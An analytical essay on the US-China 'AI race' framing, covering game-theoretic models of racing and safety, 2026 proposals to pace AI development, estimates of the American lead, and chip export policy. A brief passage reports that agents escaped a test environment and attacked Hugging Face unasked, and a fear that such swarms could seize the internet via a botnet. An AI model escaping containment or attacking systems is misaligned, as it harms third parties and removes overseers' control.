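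Chinese readers do something similar with American texts. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, just before the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan's first line puts the United States in a race for "global dominance", and Arbel and Tokson quote a later line that compares the contest to the space race and calls winning "imperative". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America who attended the conference, told Transformer that a Chinese participant had pointed to the first line and said it made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

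If a Chinese official proposes a safety test that would delay a model, a colleague can now point to the American plan and ask why China should slow down for a country that openly wants to dominate it. Senator Cruz made the same argument in Washington with the countries reversed. We can't tell from one unnamed participant's remark how often this happens in Beijing, but this is one way the American plan could change Chinese policy even if no one in China believes in AGI.

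In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that officials and AI companies in both countries use national security to resist regulation. If he is right, the idea of an AI race is no longer quite as Western as Ó hÉigeartaigh suggests. Chinese companies have the same reason as American ones to want fewer rules, and both can point to a foreign rival to argue for them.

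Offers of cooperation can also look like evidence of rivalry. At the Shanghai conference, China's premier, Li Qiang, announced the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which called for AI's "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness" and for common technical standards. America's AI Action Plan had just expressed concern about Chinese companies' influence on international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. In the spring of 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Someone who agrees with Bessent will see Li's proposal as another attempt to get ahead. There are grounds for some suspicion, because technical standards can favour the companies that write them, and Chinese models censor political subjects.

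Closer contact between specialists might correct some of these readings, but governments have made it harder. China launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes in February 2025 and proposed cooperation on substantial risks. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke regret that the international network of such institutes doesn't include Chinese institutions. They also note that the US Commerce Department has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations it names. Both decisions may have sound security reasons, but they leave each side more dependent on the other's public statements.

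In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Global Times published its interpretation within days. House Speaker Mike Johnson had rejected a moratorium because the United States would lose its edge over China, but the Chinese experts in the article thought he and Amodei both wanted to contain China's AI development and preserve American technological hegemony. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said that companies were talking about a slowdown in order to pressure China and stop its developers from closing the gap. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the warnings about runaway AI a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose enormous investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead.

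Amodei's text supports part of this interpretation. He wanted tighter controls on chip exports and action against distillation by Chinese laboratories, and he tied the length of any slowdown to the American lead. Under his proposal, China would get fewer chips while the United States stayed ahead. But the experts in Global Times also dismissed the safety concerns altogether. They offered no evidence that Amodei's fear of AI, which he had been expressing for years, was insincere.

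Their reasoning has the same fault as some American reasoning about China, in that nothing the other government publishes could count against it. They see an American refusal to slow down as an attempt to protect US hegemony, and an American proposal to slow down as another way of protecting it. An American who is sure that China is racing can treat China's plans as proof of ambition, and the absence of AGI from those plans as proof of secrecy.

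Global Times is more combative than China's diplomats, and its experts don't speak for the leadership. When reporters asked about the slowdown debate, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development. He did not accuse Amodei of trying to contain China. But his government also has to take account of President Trump, who declared that month, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold, even though it doesn't appear to be racing now.

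Actions that require a country to give something up are harder to explain away than words. If the United States slowed down enough to lose part of its lead, Chinese analysts would struggle to call that containment. American officials would also struggle to explain it away if China let foreign inspectors into its largest data centres. Amodei's proposal doesn't require the United States to give up its lead, and he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China chose not to slow down as well.

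## How fear of losing the lead limits safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a short mathematical model to examine whether to slow down when a rival may not. The paper is about research teams, but the model also fits countries. Race framing can change how large a lead seems and how bad it would be to lose, and the model gives both a precise meaning.

### How careful a leader can afford to be

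Each team in the model has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind which team succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

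Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses *s*, the follower can win only by going just below *s* − Δ, and its AI would then succeed with a probability of almost *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*) × *s*. The follower therefore undercuts the leader when

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ ÷ *e*.

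So the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ ÷ *e*, up to 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this result for any number of teams, because only the gap between the top two matters when all teams know each other's capabilities.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Safety the leader can hold | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80 per cent |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50 per cent |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 75 per cent |
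| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5 per cent |

If the leader is ahead by 0.2, the follower would have to give up a fifth of all possible precautions to draw level. That lead supports a safety level of only 0.2 if the two teams regard each other's victory as a catastrophe, but 0.5 if their enmity is lower, at 0.4.

A story about a race can raise enmity, *e*, by persuading people that a rival's victory would be unbearable. It can also lower safety by persuading the leader that the rival is closer than it is. At an enmity of 0.4, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 but believes its lead is 0.1 will choose a safety level of 0.25 instead of 0.5. It will take the extra risk unnecessarily, since it would have won at 0.5 anyway.

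The enmity in the inequality is the follower's, meaning how much it dreads the leader's victory. The paper assumes that every team has the same enmity, but if teams differ, the follower's enmity is the main limit on how cautious the leader can be. American laboratories' room for caution would then depend partly on what Chinese officials think an American win would bring. The Trump administration may have reduced that room by announcing that it wants "global dominance".

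The model also supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a longer lead makes AI safer, since safety rises with the lead, Δ. But extending the lead can reduce safety if it makes the follower more hostile. If export controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised the follower's enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the safety level would fall from 0.5 to 0.375.

*Racing to the precipice* has become a standard reference for the idea of a race to the bottom on safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its model and calculates a team's expected payoff before anyone knows who will lead. That payoff is proportional to the expected level of safety, regardless of the enmity between teams. All the teams would therefore gain from a binding agreement to take more precautions, even though each has a reason to take fewer without one.

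### When it is dangerous to know more

Armstrong and colleagues also found that disaster is least likely when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, differences in skill and resources can outweigh anything a team gains by skimping on safety. In that case, the paper's formulas put the risk of disaster at zero if neither team knows any capabilities, about 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and about 42 per cent if each knows both.

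A team that knows nothing must set its precautions for the average case, in which cutting them adds danger and probably doesn't change who wins. A team that sees a rival just behind it knows it has to cut precautions to stay ahead. The risk ranking of the two better-informed cases can reverse when enmity is low and skill matters little. When everything is known, having five teams instead of two would raise the risk in this example from 42 to 67 per cent, and halving the enmity between two teams would lower it to 23 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend merging projects and building trust between groups and nations. They warn that keeping capabilities secret could make trust harder to build, although their result on information might seem a reason for secrecy.

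The model is deliberately simple. Every team chooses once, the winner takes everything, and any team can make its AI completely safe by giving up enough speed, though nobody knows whether this is true of superintelligence. Armstrong and colleagues also exclude enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Such preferences may exist. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials in an AI race could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. The model is useful for showing whether each factor raises or lowers the danger, but it can't be used to estimate how large the danger is, because no one has measured the enmity between Washington and Beijing.

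### Races without a finish line

A country that can change its speed and see what its rival does next has more options than the teams in the 2013 model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can each change speed at any time, from a full pause to a maximum. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than that maximum. Once the more advanced AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk rises as the gap grows. Until a disaster strikes, each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

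If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, pacing is stable and racing is not. In between, either can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds the same pattern in a simpler game in which each side is always safe or always unsafe. Both sides choose to be unsafe if unsafe development has less than about a 52 per cent chance of wiping out their winnings, both choose to be safe above about 92 per cent, and either outcome is stable between those figures. A story about the rival could matter most in that middle range, because a side that expects the other to race should race too, while a side that expects restraint can hold back too.

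Fudenberg and Koh's formula also shows when both firms would be better off pacing. Suppose profits would grow by 50 per cent a year if both firms raced, and safety research moves at half their top speed, so pacing would allow growth of 25 per cent. Both firms then gain from pacing if racing would expose them to a disaster risk of more than 25 per cent a year. But a risk above that level is not enough by itself to make pacing stable, because a firm that races alone also takes profits from the other.

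In the stable form of pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader sometimes pauses while the follower races to catch up. The leader accepts this because catching up wins the follower no permanent prize, and because a disaster would ruin them both. The fear of being overtaken is much harder to overcome in a race with a finish line. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

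They reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of knowing a rival's progress. If firms can hide their progress for a while, one that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds, which makes cheating more attractive and pacing harder to sustain. The two results are compatible because a team that chooses only once can use information about its rival only to calculate how much safety to give up, while a firm that can respond later needs it to catch cheating. Governments negotiating a slowdown are more like the firms, which is an argument for allowing inspections.

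Rivalry is only part of what keeps developers from slowing down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the obstacles to slowing down into impatience for future benefits, the harm that one developer's risk-taking does to others, and the contest for first place. An American company with no Chinese competitors would therefore still have reasons to hurry.

### Proposals to slow down in 2026

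Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards it requires for more dangerous models, included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Like the 2013 formula, the new rule ties the amount of caution to the size of the lead. The rule is defensible, since a company that stops alone may let a less careful one take over. But at most one company can be well ahead of all the others. If every laboratory adopted the rule, none would pause in a close race, which is when Armstrong and colleagues expect the most danger. The competitor could also be American, so the rule would apply even if China had no AI industry.

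In July, employees of the leading laboratories circulated an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had over 1,100 signatures when it came out, according to the AI Daily Brief, and over 1,300 by late September, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. They wrote that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace" and urged the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they did not promise to slow down. In the models, companies that would all prefer to go slower can't do so until each can check on the others, and the letter's request addresses that obstacle.

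In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies had to slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

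Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting training.

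Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He wrote that current models are a "gold mine" for such research, and that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. But Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he also accepts that democratic countries can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows.

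Satisfying both conditions is hard. Suppose that American models are seven months ahead and that China keeps going at its present speed whatever the United States does. American companies could stop for seven months or work at half speed for fourteen. Either choice would delay any given level of capability by seven months, and China would catch up. A year or two of extra time therefore requires a longer lead, a slower China or an agreement. Amodei wants all three, but the first two steps of his plan don't include an agreement with China, and only the first step is in Anthropic's power.

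Other executives welcomed the essay. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis among the essay's supporters and reports that Altman committed OpenAI to admitting independent evaluators. Some critics suspected that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies. Leavy (2026) sided with President Trump in the UnHerd article *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

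Trump refused. He argued that the United States could not risk losing its lead and called safety warnings a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*. But he also said that America was ahead of China "and all others", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in a clip played on a Brookings podcast, described China as "trailing substantially". In the model, a large lead should allow more caution. The refusal makes more sense as a case of very high enmity, in which losing would be so bad that even a small chance of it seems too great. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum expressed that view in another clip, saying that America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

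Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks what counts as a lead in AI, in which capabilities, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a small advantage in models becomes military domination, when factories, energy and alliances matter too. His questions apply to Trump's position at least as much as to Amodei's, because Trump treats any loss of the lead as intolerable without saying what the country would lose.

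The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, urged the two governments to use a dialogue planned for September, with Bessent leading the American delegation, to share their concerns about losing control of AI models and begin discussing how to moderate the speed of development. It did not expect a treaty. Even a limited exchange could help if it changed what each side expects the other to do.

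### How far ahead American models are

How long a slowdown could safely last depends on the size of the lead, which people measure in several ways. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, combines work by two research groups, Epoch AI and the Institute for Progress (IFP). Kyle Chan compared test results in his testimony to Congress. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, focuses on computing power. Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses the difference in performance scores.

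| Source | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Public release dates of comparable models | About 7 months on average |
| ChinaTalk | Release dates, plus the time that laboratories keep models to themselves | About 9 months |
| IFP | Computing power of the top laboratories, converted into time | About 13 months, or 6.5 after distillation |
| Chan | Scores on many benchmarks | "Several months or more" |
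| *Mutually Assured Deregulation* | Difference in performance | 2 per cent, down from 9 per cent thirteen months earlier |
| Parrack | Total AI computing power | About 9 to 1 |

Most of these figures don't contradict one another. Epoch's is based on when the public could use a model, and it probably understates the real lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The two-month correction is the ChinaTalk author's guess. A difference in scores is the least informative measure of the lead in time, because two models can both get nearly everything right on an easy test even if one developer reached that level long before the other.

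IFP's estimate starts from computing power. America's top laboratories have about 16 times as much as China's, counting what Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power, IFP expects that advantage alone to produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that Chinese laboratories recover about half of this by distillation, which leaves six and a half months, close to Epoch's figure. The agreement is encouraging, but IFP's estimate for distillation rests on scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's own experiments with R1.

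ChinaTalk concludes from these figures that China is about 6 to 7 months behind the United States and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow. The author compares this to drafting in cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind another. Chinese laboratories can follow through distillation, but also by reading about methods that Americans have already proved, stealing secrets, or waiting a few months and buying the same training data for much less. The author therefore suspects that following shortens China's lag by somewhat more than the 6.5 months that IFP attributes to distillation.

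Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of learning from its models' outputs on a large scale. In February 2026 it disclosed about 16 million such exchanges with its models. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of them, mostly to learn how the models write software on their own. In September Anthropic described a campaign by Alibaba with 151 million exchanges. It believes its new defences have cut the data such campaigns collect by 90 to 99 per cent. ChinaTalk doubts this will last, since resellers in China still offer access to Claude, and users can see the code and commands a model produces even if its reasoning is hidden.

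### What a delay would cost

If Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, the assumption that China would continue at full speed is wrong. If American laboratories kept developing models as fast as before but held each one back for an extra six months, and nothing else changed, Chinese models would be only about a month behind the best public American ones. But Chinese laboratories would also be learning from models six months older, and following American models is worth about six and a half months to them. In the best case for the United States, the two effects would nearly cancel out, leaving Chinese models about as far behind the public American ones as they are now and further behind those inside the laboratories.

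Six months would then also be close to the longest the United States could delay releases without losing any of its public lead. Once Chinese laboratories had no new American work to follow, each further month of delay would shorten that lead by a month. The real limit is probably lower, because holding back a release doesn't stop theft, gossip or published research. American companies would also lose revenue, although ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

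A release delay would give testers more time, but it would not pace AI development, which would continue inside the laboratories. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after escaping from a test environment, so a rule about releases would not have stopped them. To address that kind of danger, a government would have to slow development, for example by limiting the computing power that companies use for research.

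ChinaTalk expects such a limit to shrink the American lead without ending it. Each step in capability requires several times as much computing power as the last, so giving up a large share of that power would set American laboratories back less than one might expect. As a rough illustration, IFP converts a sixteenfold advantage in computing power into 13 months. That advantage is four doublings, so each halving of American computing power would shorten the lead by a little over three months. A lead of six or seven months would shrink to between three and four if Chinese laboratories still gained as much from copying American work. They might gain less, since there would be less new American work to copy. *America First*, an essay on Substack, considers it very plausible that slowing American laboratories would also slow open models elsewhere.

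Parrack is more optimistic because he thinks the real American advantage is computing power rather than the few months' lead in models. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. With equally capable AI, the American laboratory could match the Chinese one's speed with less than a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. Even if Chinese models caught up, the United States could run about nine times as many models as China.

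If American laboratories do research almost twice as fast, their lead should keep growing, yet measurements put Chinese models only about seven months behind. Drafting, in which Chinese laboratories benefit from American work, could explain the difference. In that case, the American advantage is worth less until American laboratories protect their work better. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" as long as another country can steal it, and he counts the time to improve security among the benefits of pacing. His case also depends on export controls. If China obtained far more chips, the ratio of 9 to 1 would fall, and the United States would have less room to slow down.

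These estimates weaken the claim that any delay would let China win. On current figures, the United States could probably delay for a few months and keep its lead. The estimates don't show that it could do so if it delayed alone for the year or two Amodei hopes for, and the effect of a longer delay would depend on what China did.

### Whether the lead is worth the risk

The best argument for staying ahead is that somebody will set the rules for powerful AI, and that a democracy would set better ones. Anthropic made this case in its May 2026 paper on competition with China, which described the task as "largely to avoid squandering our advantage". The Decoder (2026) notes that the paper came out during Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls. But a country can try to keep its lead by denying its rival chips and guarding its own laboratories, without developing AI as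 fast as possible.

Rendall and colleagues object to racing for three reasons: the United States might lose, the race might cause a war, and whoever wins might lose control of the AI. Supporters of racing can answer the first objection by saying that a country that doesn't try is even more likely to lose. The second is harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that either country would attack the other's AI programme, because both have nuclear weapons and many leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they think a government might do so again if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

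Losing control of AI is the danger that speed increases most directly. Racing leaves alignment research with less time, less money and fewer people. It also encourages secrecy, which prevents outsiders from discussing the risks properly, and makes it harder for the two countries to do safety research together. The least cautious developer may then determine the outcome for everyone.

Aschenbrenner answers that a leader can "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes a government that wants to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. They wrote this in 2026, after Trump had rejected a slowdown while claiming to be ahead of everyone. They add that a monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator inside the United States. A lead could still make AI safer, but that depends on politicians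 choosing to use it for safety, which they may never do.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Rendall's two co-authors, argue that racing is not in a country's own interest. They say it adds to risks that the racing country shares, its benefits may be smaller than people think, and it makes the other country more likely to race. Supporters of racing treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country should race whatever the other does. A standard prisoner's dilemma assumes that one player's choice can't influence the other's, which fits governments badly because they watch each other for years.

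In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri accepts that AI raises real security problems and asks whether removing safety rules would help solve them. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it would, and says this belief rests on three assumptions: that a technological lead will last, that rules slow innovation considerably, and that the speed gained is worth more to national security than the protection lost.

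Abiri disputes the first assumption by citing the fall in the performance gap from nine to two per cent. This fall shows that a specific advantage disappears quickly, but Epoch's figures suggest that a gap of some months can persist as both sides advance. The effect on safety depends on how much such a gap matters. If the first country to reach some level of AI wins for good, even a few months matter enormously, and a small lead creates the most pressure to cut corners. If nobody wins for good, Abiri is right that a country gains very little by giving up its safeguards.

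His evidence on the second assumption comes mostly from outside AI. Much of the research concerns environmental rules, which one review found have generally had small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner inventions. These findings are less reassuring about AI than about regulation in general, because carmakers and power companies don't compete over leads of seven months. The events of 2026 offer more direct support. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If more careful work would have prevented some of these setbacks, safety slows a company less than the 2013 model assumes, and a company might even get further by going more slowly.

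Addressing the third assumption, Abiri expects weaker rules to help attackers with cyberattacks and disinformation soon, make biological weapons easier to build later, and eventually leave governments unable to control AGI. These dangers don't stay in the country that creates them, so an American rule can protect Americans even if China never adopts it. This argument supports testing and security requirements more strongly than a long slowdown, because it doesn't depend on how China responds.

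A country can also make a rival's AI safer without giving up any of its lead. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have been a disaster for the United States too. Rendall and colleagues propose sharing solutions to the alignment problem for the same reason. Some safety techniques may also make models more useful, and a government would hesitate to share those with a competitor. But a method that only helps developers keep control of their systems would be worth giving to China even if the United States intended to stay ahead.

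## Why the framing persists

By November 2026 President Trump was saying that the United States led in AI "by a lot", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. Most measurements also put American models at least several months ahead. Trump and his officials nevertheless kept describing AI as a race the country must not lose.

The framing persists partly because of how people argue about the race. They interpret new events as part of it, change what counts as winning, and never say how large a lead would be enough. People have also kept using the language despite agreements with China. A simpler explanation is that the United States and China really are rivals.

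### How people read DeepSeek's R1

A week after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. Investors reasoned that developers would need fewer chips if a Chinese company could build a reasoning model so cheaply. The surprise may have come partly from an old stereotype of Chinese people as "copycats", which, according to the Sinica Podcast, lingers. Politicians and executives then used R1 to support four different policies.

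| Conclusion | Who drew it | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten export controls | Dario Amodei; the leaders of the House Select Committee on China | DeepSeek would do even better with more chips, and Nvidia could still sell China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the rules |
| Loosen export controls | Critics of the controls, later joined by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive | The controls had failed and had spurred Chinese companies to develop faster |
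| Regulate AI less | David Sacks; OpenAI | Biden's executive order had held American companies back, and the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing" |
| Spend more on data centres | Sam Altman | Computing power mattered more than ever |

Most of these people had wanted the same policy before R1. Altman's OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres with its partners, the day after DeepSeek released R1. Sacks's conclusion had the least to do with R1. Biden's order mainly required companies to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government, and it had not stopped OpenAI from releasing a comparable model four months before DeepSeek did.

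The $5.6 million figure that alarmed investors comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it developed R1. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and wrote that it left out earlier research and experiments. In September 2025 the company reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which Amodei valued at roughly $1 billion. DeepSeek's final training runs were therefore cheap, but they depended on an expensive stock of chips and a good deal of earlier work.

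Both models were trained on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the Commerce Department tightened its rules in October 2023. In June 2025 an American official accused DeepSeek of trying to obtain banned chips through shell companies in South-East Asia. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used H800s it had acquired lawfully. If so, R1 is evidence about the first year of the controls, but not about whether the stricter rules work.

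These facts give some support to the case for tighter controls, since DeepSeek relied on a chip that the first rule did not cover. They also fit Huang's view that restrictions pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient. They are not relevant to whether American states should regulate AI.

People reacted in much the same way to Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Within a day it replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for frontend coding, which covers the parts of a website or app that users see. No Chinese model had done that before, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). According to the newsletter Debate Arguments, people immediately claimed that China had erased the American lead. Sacks, who had left the White House by then, cited the model to argue against regulation and bans on data centres.

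A leaderboard for frontend coding measures a small part of what a model can do. Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* judged K3 slightly less capable than the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which is compatible with a gap of several months. It also argued that the US government's unpredictable decisions about access to those models were driving customers to Chinese ones. If so, Sacks's critics could just as easily have used K3 to argue for steadier American policy.

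### Changing definitions of winning

Late in Biden's presidency, officials worried that China might reach AGI first. Under Trump, Sacks defined winning as having the world run on American technology. The idea behind this definition is older. ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race* argued that neither algorithms nor chips would give the West a lasting lead, because Chinese companies could read published research, hire experts, download or steal models, and smuggle chips or rent them abroad. It also argued that the countries that gained most from earlier technologies were those that spread them best, so the United States should concentrate on diffusion, the spread of AI through its economy.

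Huang and Sacks used this kind of reasoning to defend chip sales to China. They agreed with people who wanted to ban the sales that America had to beat China, but they pointed out that developers who learn to use Nvidia's chips and software tend to stay with them. If Nvidia couldn't sell in China, Huawei would have that market to itself and could use the revenue to improve its chips and export them. Sacks therefore saw each advanced chip sold to China as a sale Huawei didn't get, while someone who wants America to train the most capable model would see it as a loss.

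His definition has its own problem, because the American "technology stack" includes both chips and models, and a gain for one can be a loss for the other. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's chips. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten then built Japan's largest model on V3, with some money from the Japanese government. Nvidia sold the chips, but a close American ally built on a Chinese company's model.

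The administration has followed each definition at different times. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20 to China. It reversed the decision in July, after Huang met Trump. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's rated computing power, if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue.

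By November 2026 the cabinet was openly divided. Lutnick favoured selling chips, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more hawkish, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Trump said he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but that China would then make its own. Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before Trump left for Asia. He had faced scrutiny over his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, as Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that national security or company secrets had been compromised.

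On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access, in which Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres abroad without importing the chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). DeepSeek trained V3 in just under two months on 2,048 H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. The same training on 750 such chips would take about five months, so the limit would slow a company that trains on rented chips but might not stop it.

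The department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this as a sign of how divided the government was. The rule also formally cancelled Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced and would have limited chip sales to much of the world. A few days later Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, KJZZ reported. If he means it, that will make it harder for the world to run on American technology.

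The sales to China have not worked as either side predicted. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own. With so few orders, the H200 has so far done little to make Chinese companies dependent on it or to help China catch up.

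Others have added conditions for winning. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that leading at the frontier is "not sufficient" and that the United States must also lead in open-weight models and the rest of the stack. A government can have good reasons to change its goals, and officials who doubt that AGI is near should not organise policy around reaching it first. But people call all of these goals "winning the AI race", so a Chinese success in any one of them can make it seem that America is losing the whole race.

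### Why no lead seems large enough

On a trip to Washington in 2026, Zilan Qian heard from several people that the United States needed tighter export controls and a larger lead before it could comfortably slow down. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. In an essay that December, Qian examined what she calls the "but China" bundle, six beliefs about Chinese advantages that people use to argue against regulation even though Chinese models keep trailing on general measures of capability. Three concern inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and three concern its use (commercial products, open-weight models and diffusion through the economy). For each input, she asks whether China's advantage could change who leads during a slowdown.

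Qian's evidence on talent is mostly that Chinese researchers in America tend to stay there. She adds that at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic. That comparison can also support the opposite view, since DeepSeek came within months of the leading American models with so few people. Her figures also don't show where today's graduates will choose to work. But a change in their choices would take years to affect the frontier, which is a good reason to leave talent out of a decision about a short slowdown.

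China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian answers that China generates less per person and that industry uses almost two-thirds of it. The figure per person matters little to a data centre, which needs spare capacity nearby. Her better argument is that electricity can't replace the advanced chips and memory that China lacks. Aschenbrenner would reply that this could change, since he expects electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips do. If Chinese chips improve or the controls loosen, China could use its power plants sooner than America could build new ones. In the 2026 midterm elections, American voters in both parties also opposed unrestrained data centre construction, according to KJZZ. The electricity argument is a serious one about the 2030s, but it doesn't make a slowdown of a few months much riskier.

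The belief that China has better data rests on its surveillance system and its companies' access to Chinese websites that are closed to foreigners. Qian points out that only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese, and that apps such as WeChat withhold their data from other Chinese companies as well as foreign ones. Laboratories in both countries therefore begin by training on much the same, mostly Western, internet. She also cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that post-training, the later stage in which developers improve a model on specific tasks, will grow from about 5 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to 55 per cent by late 2026. Raw data is of little use for post-training, and Chinese laboratories still buy much of the specialised data they need.

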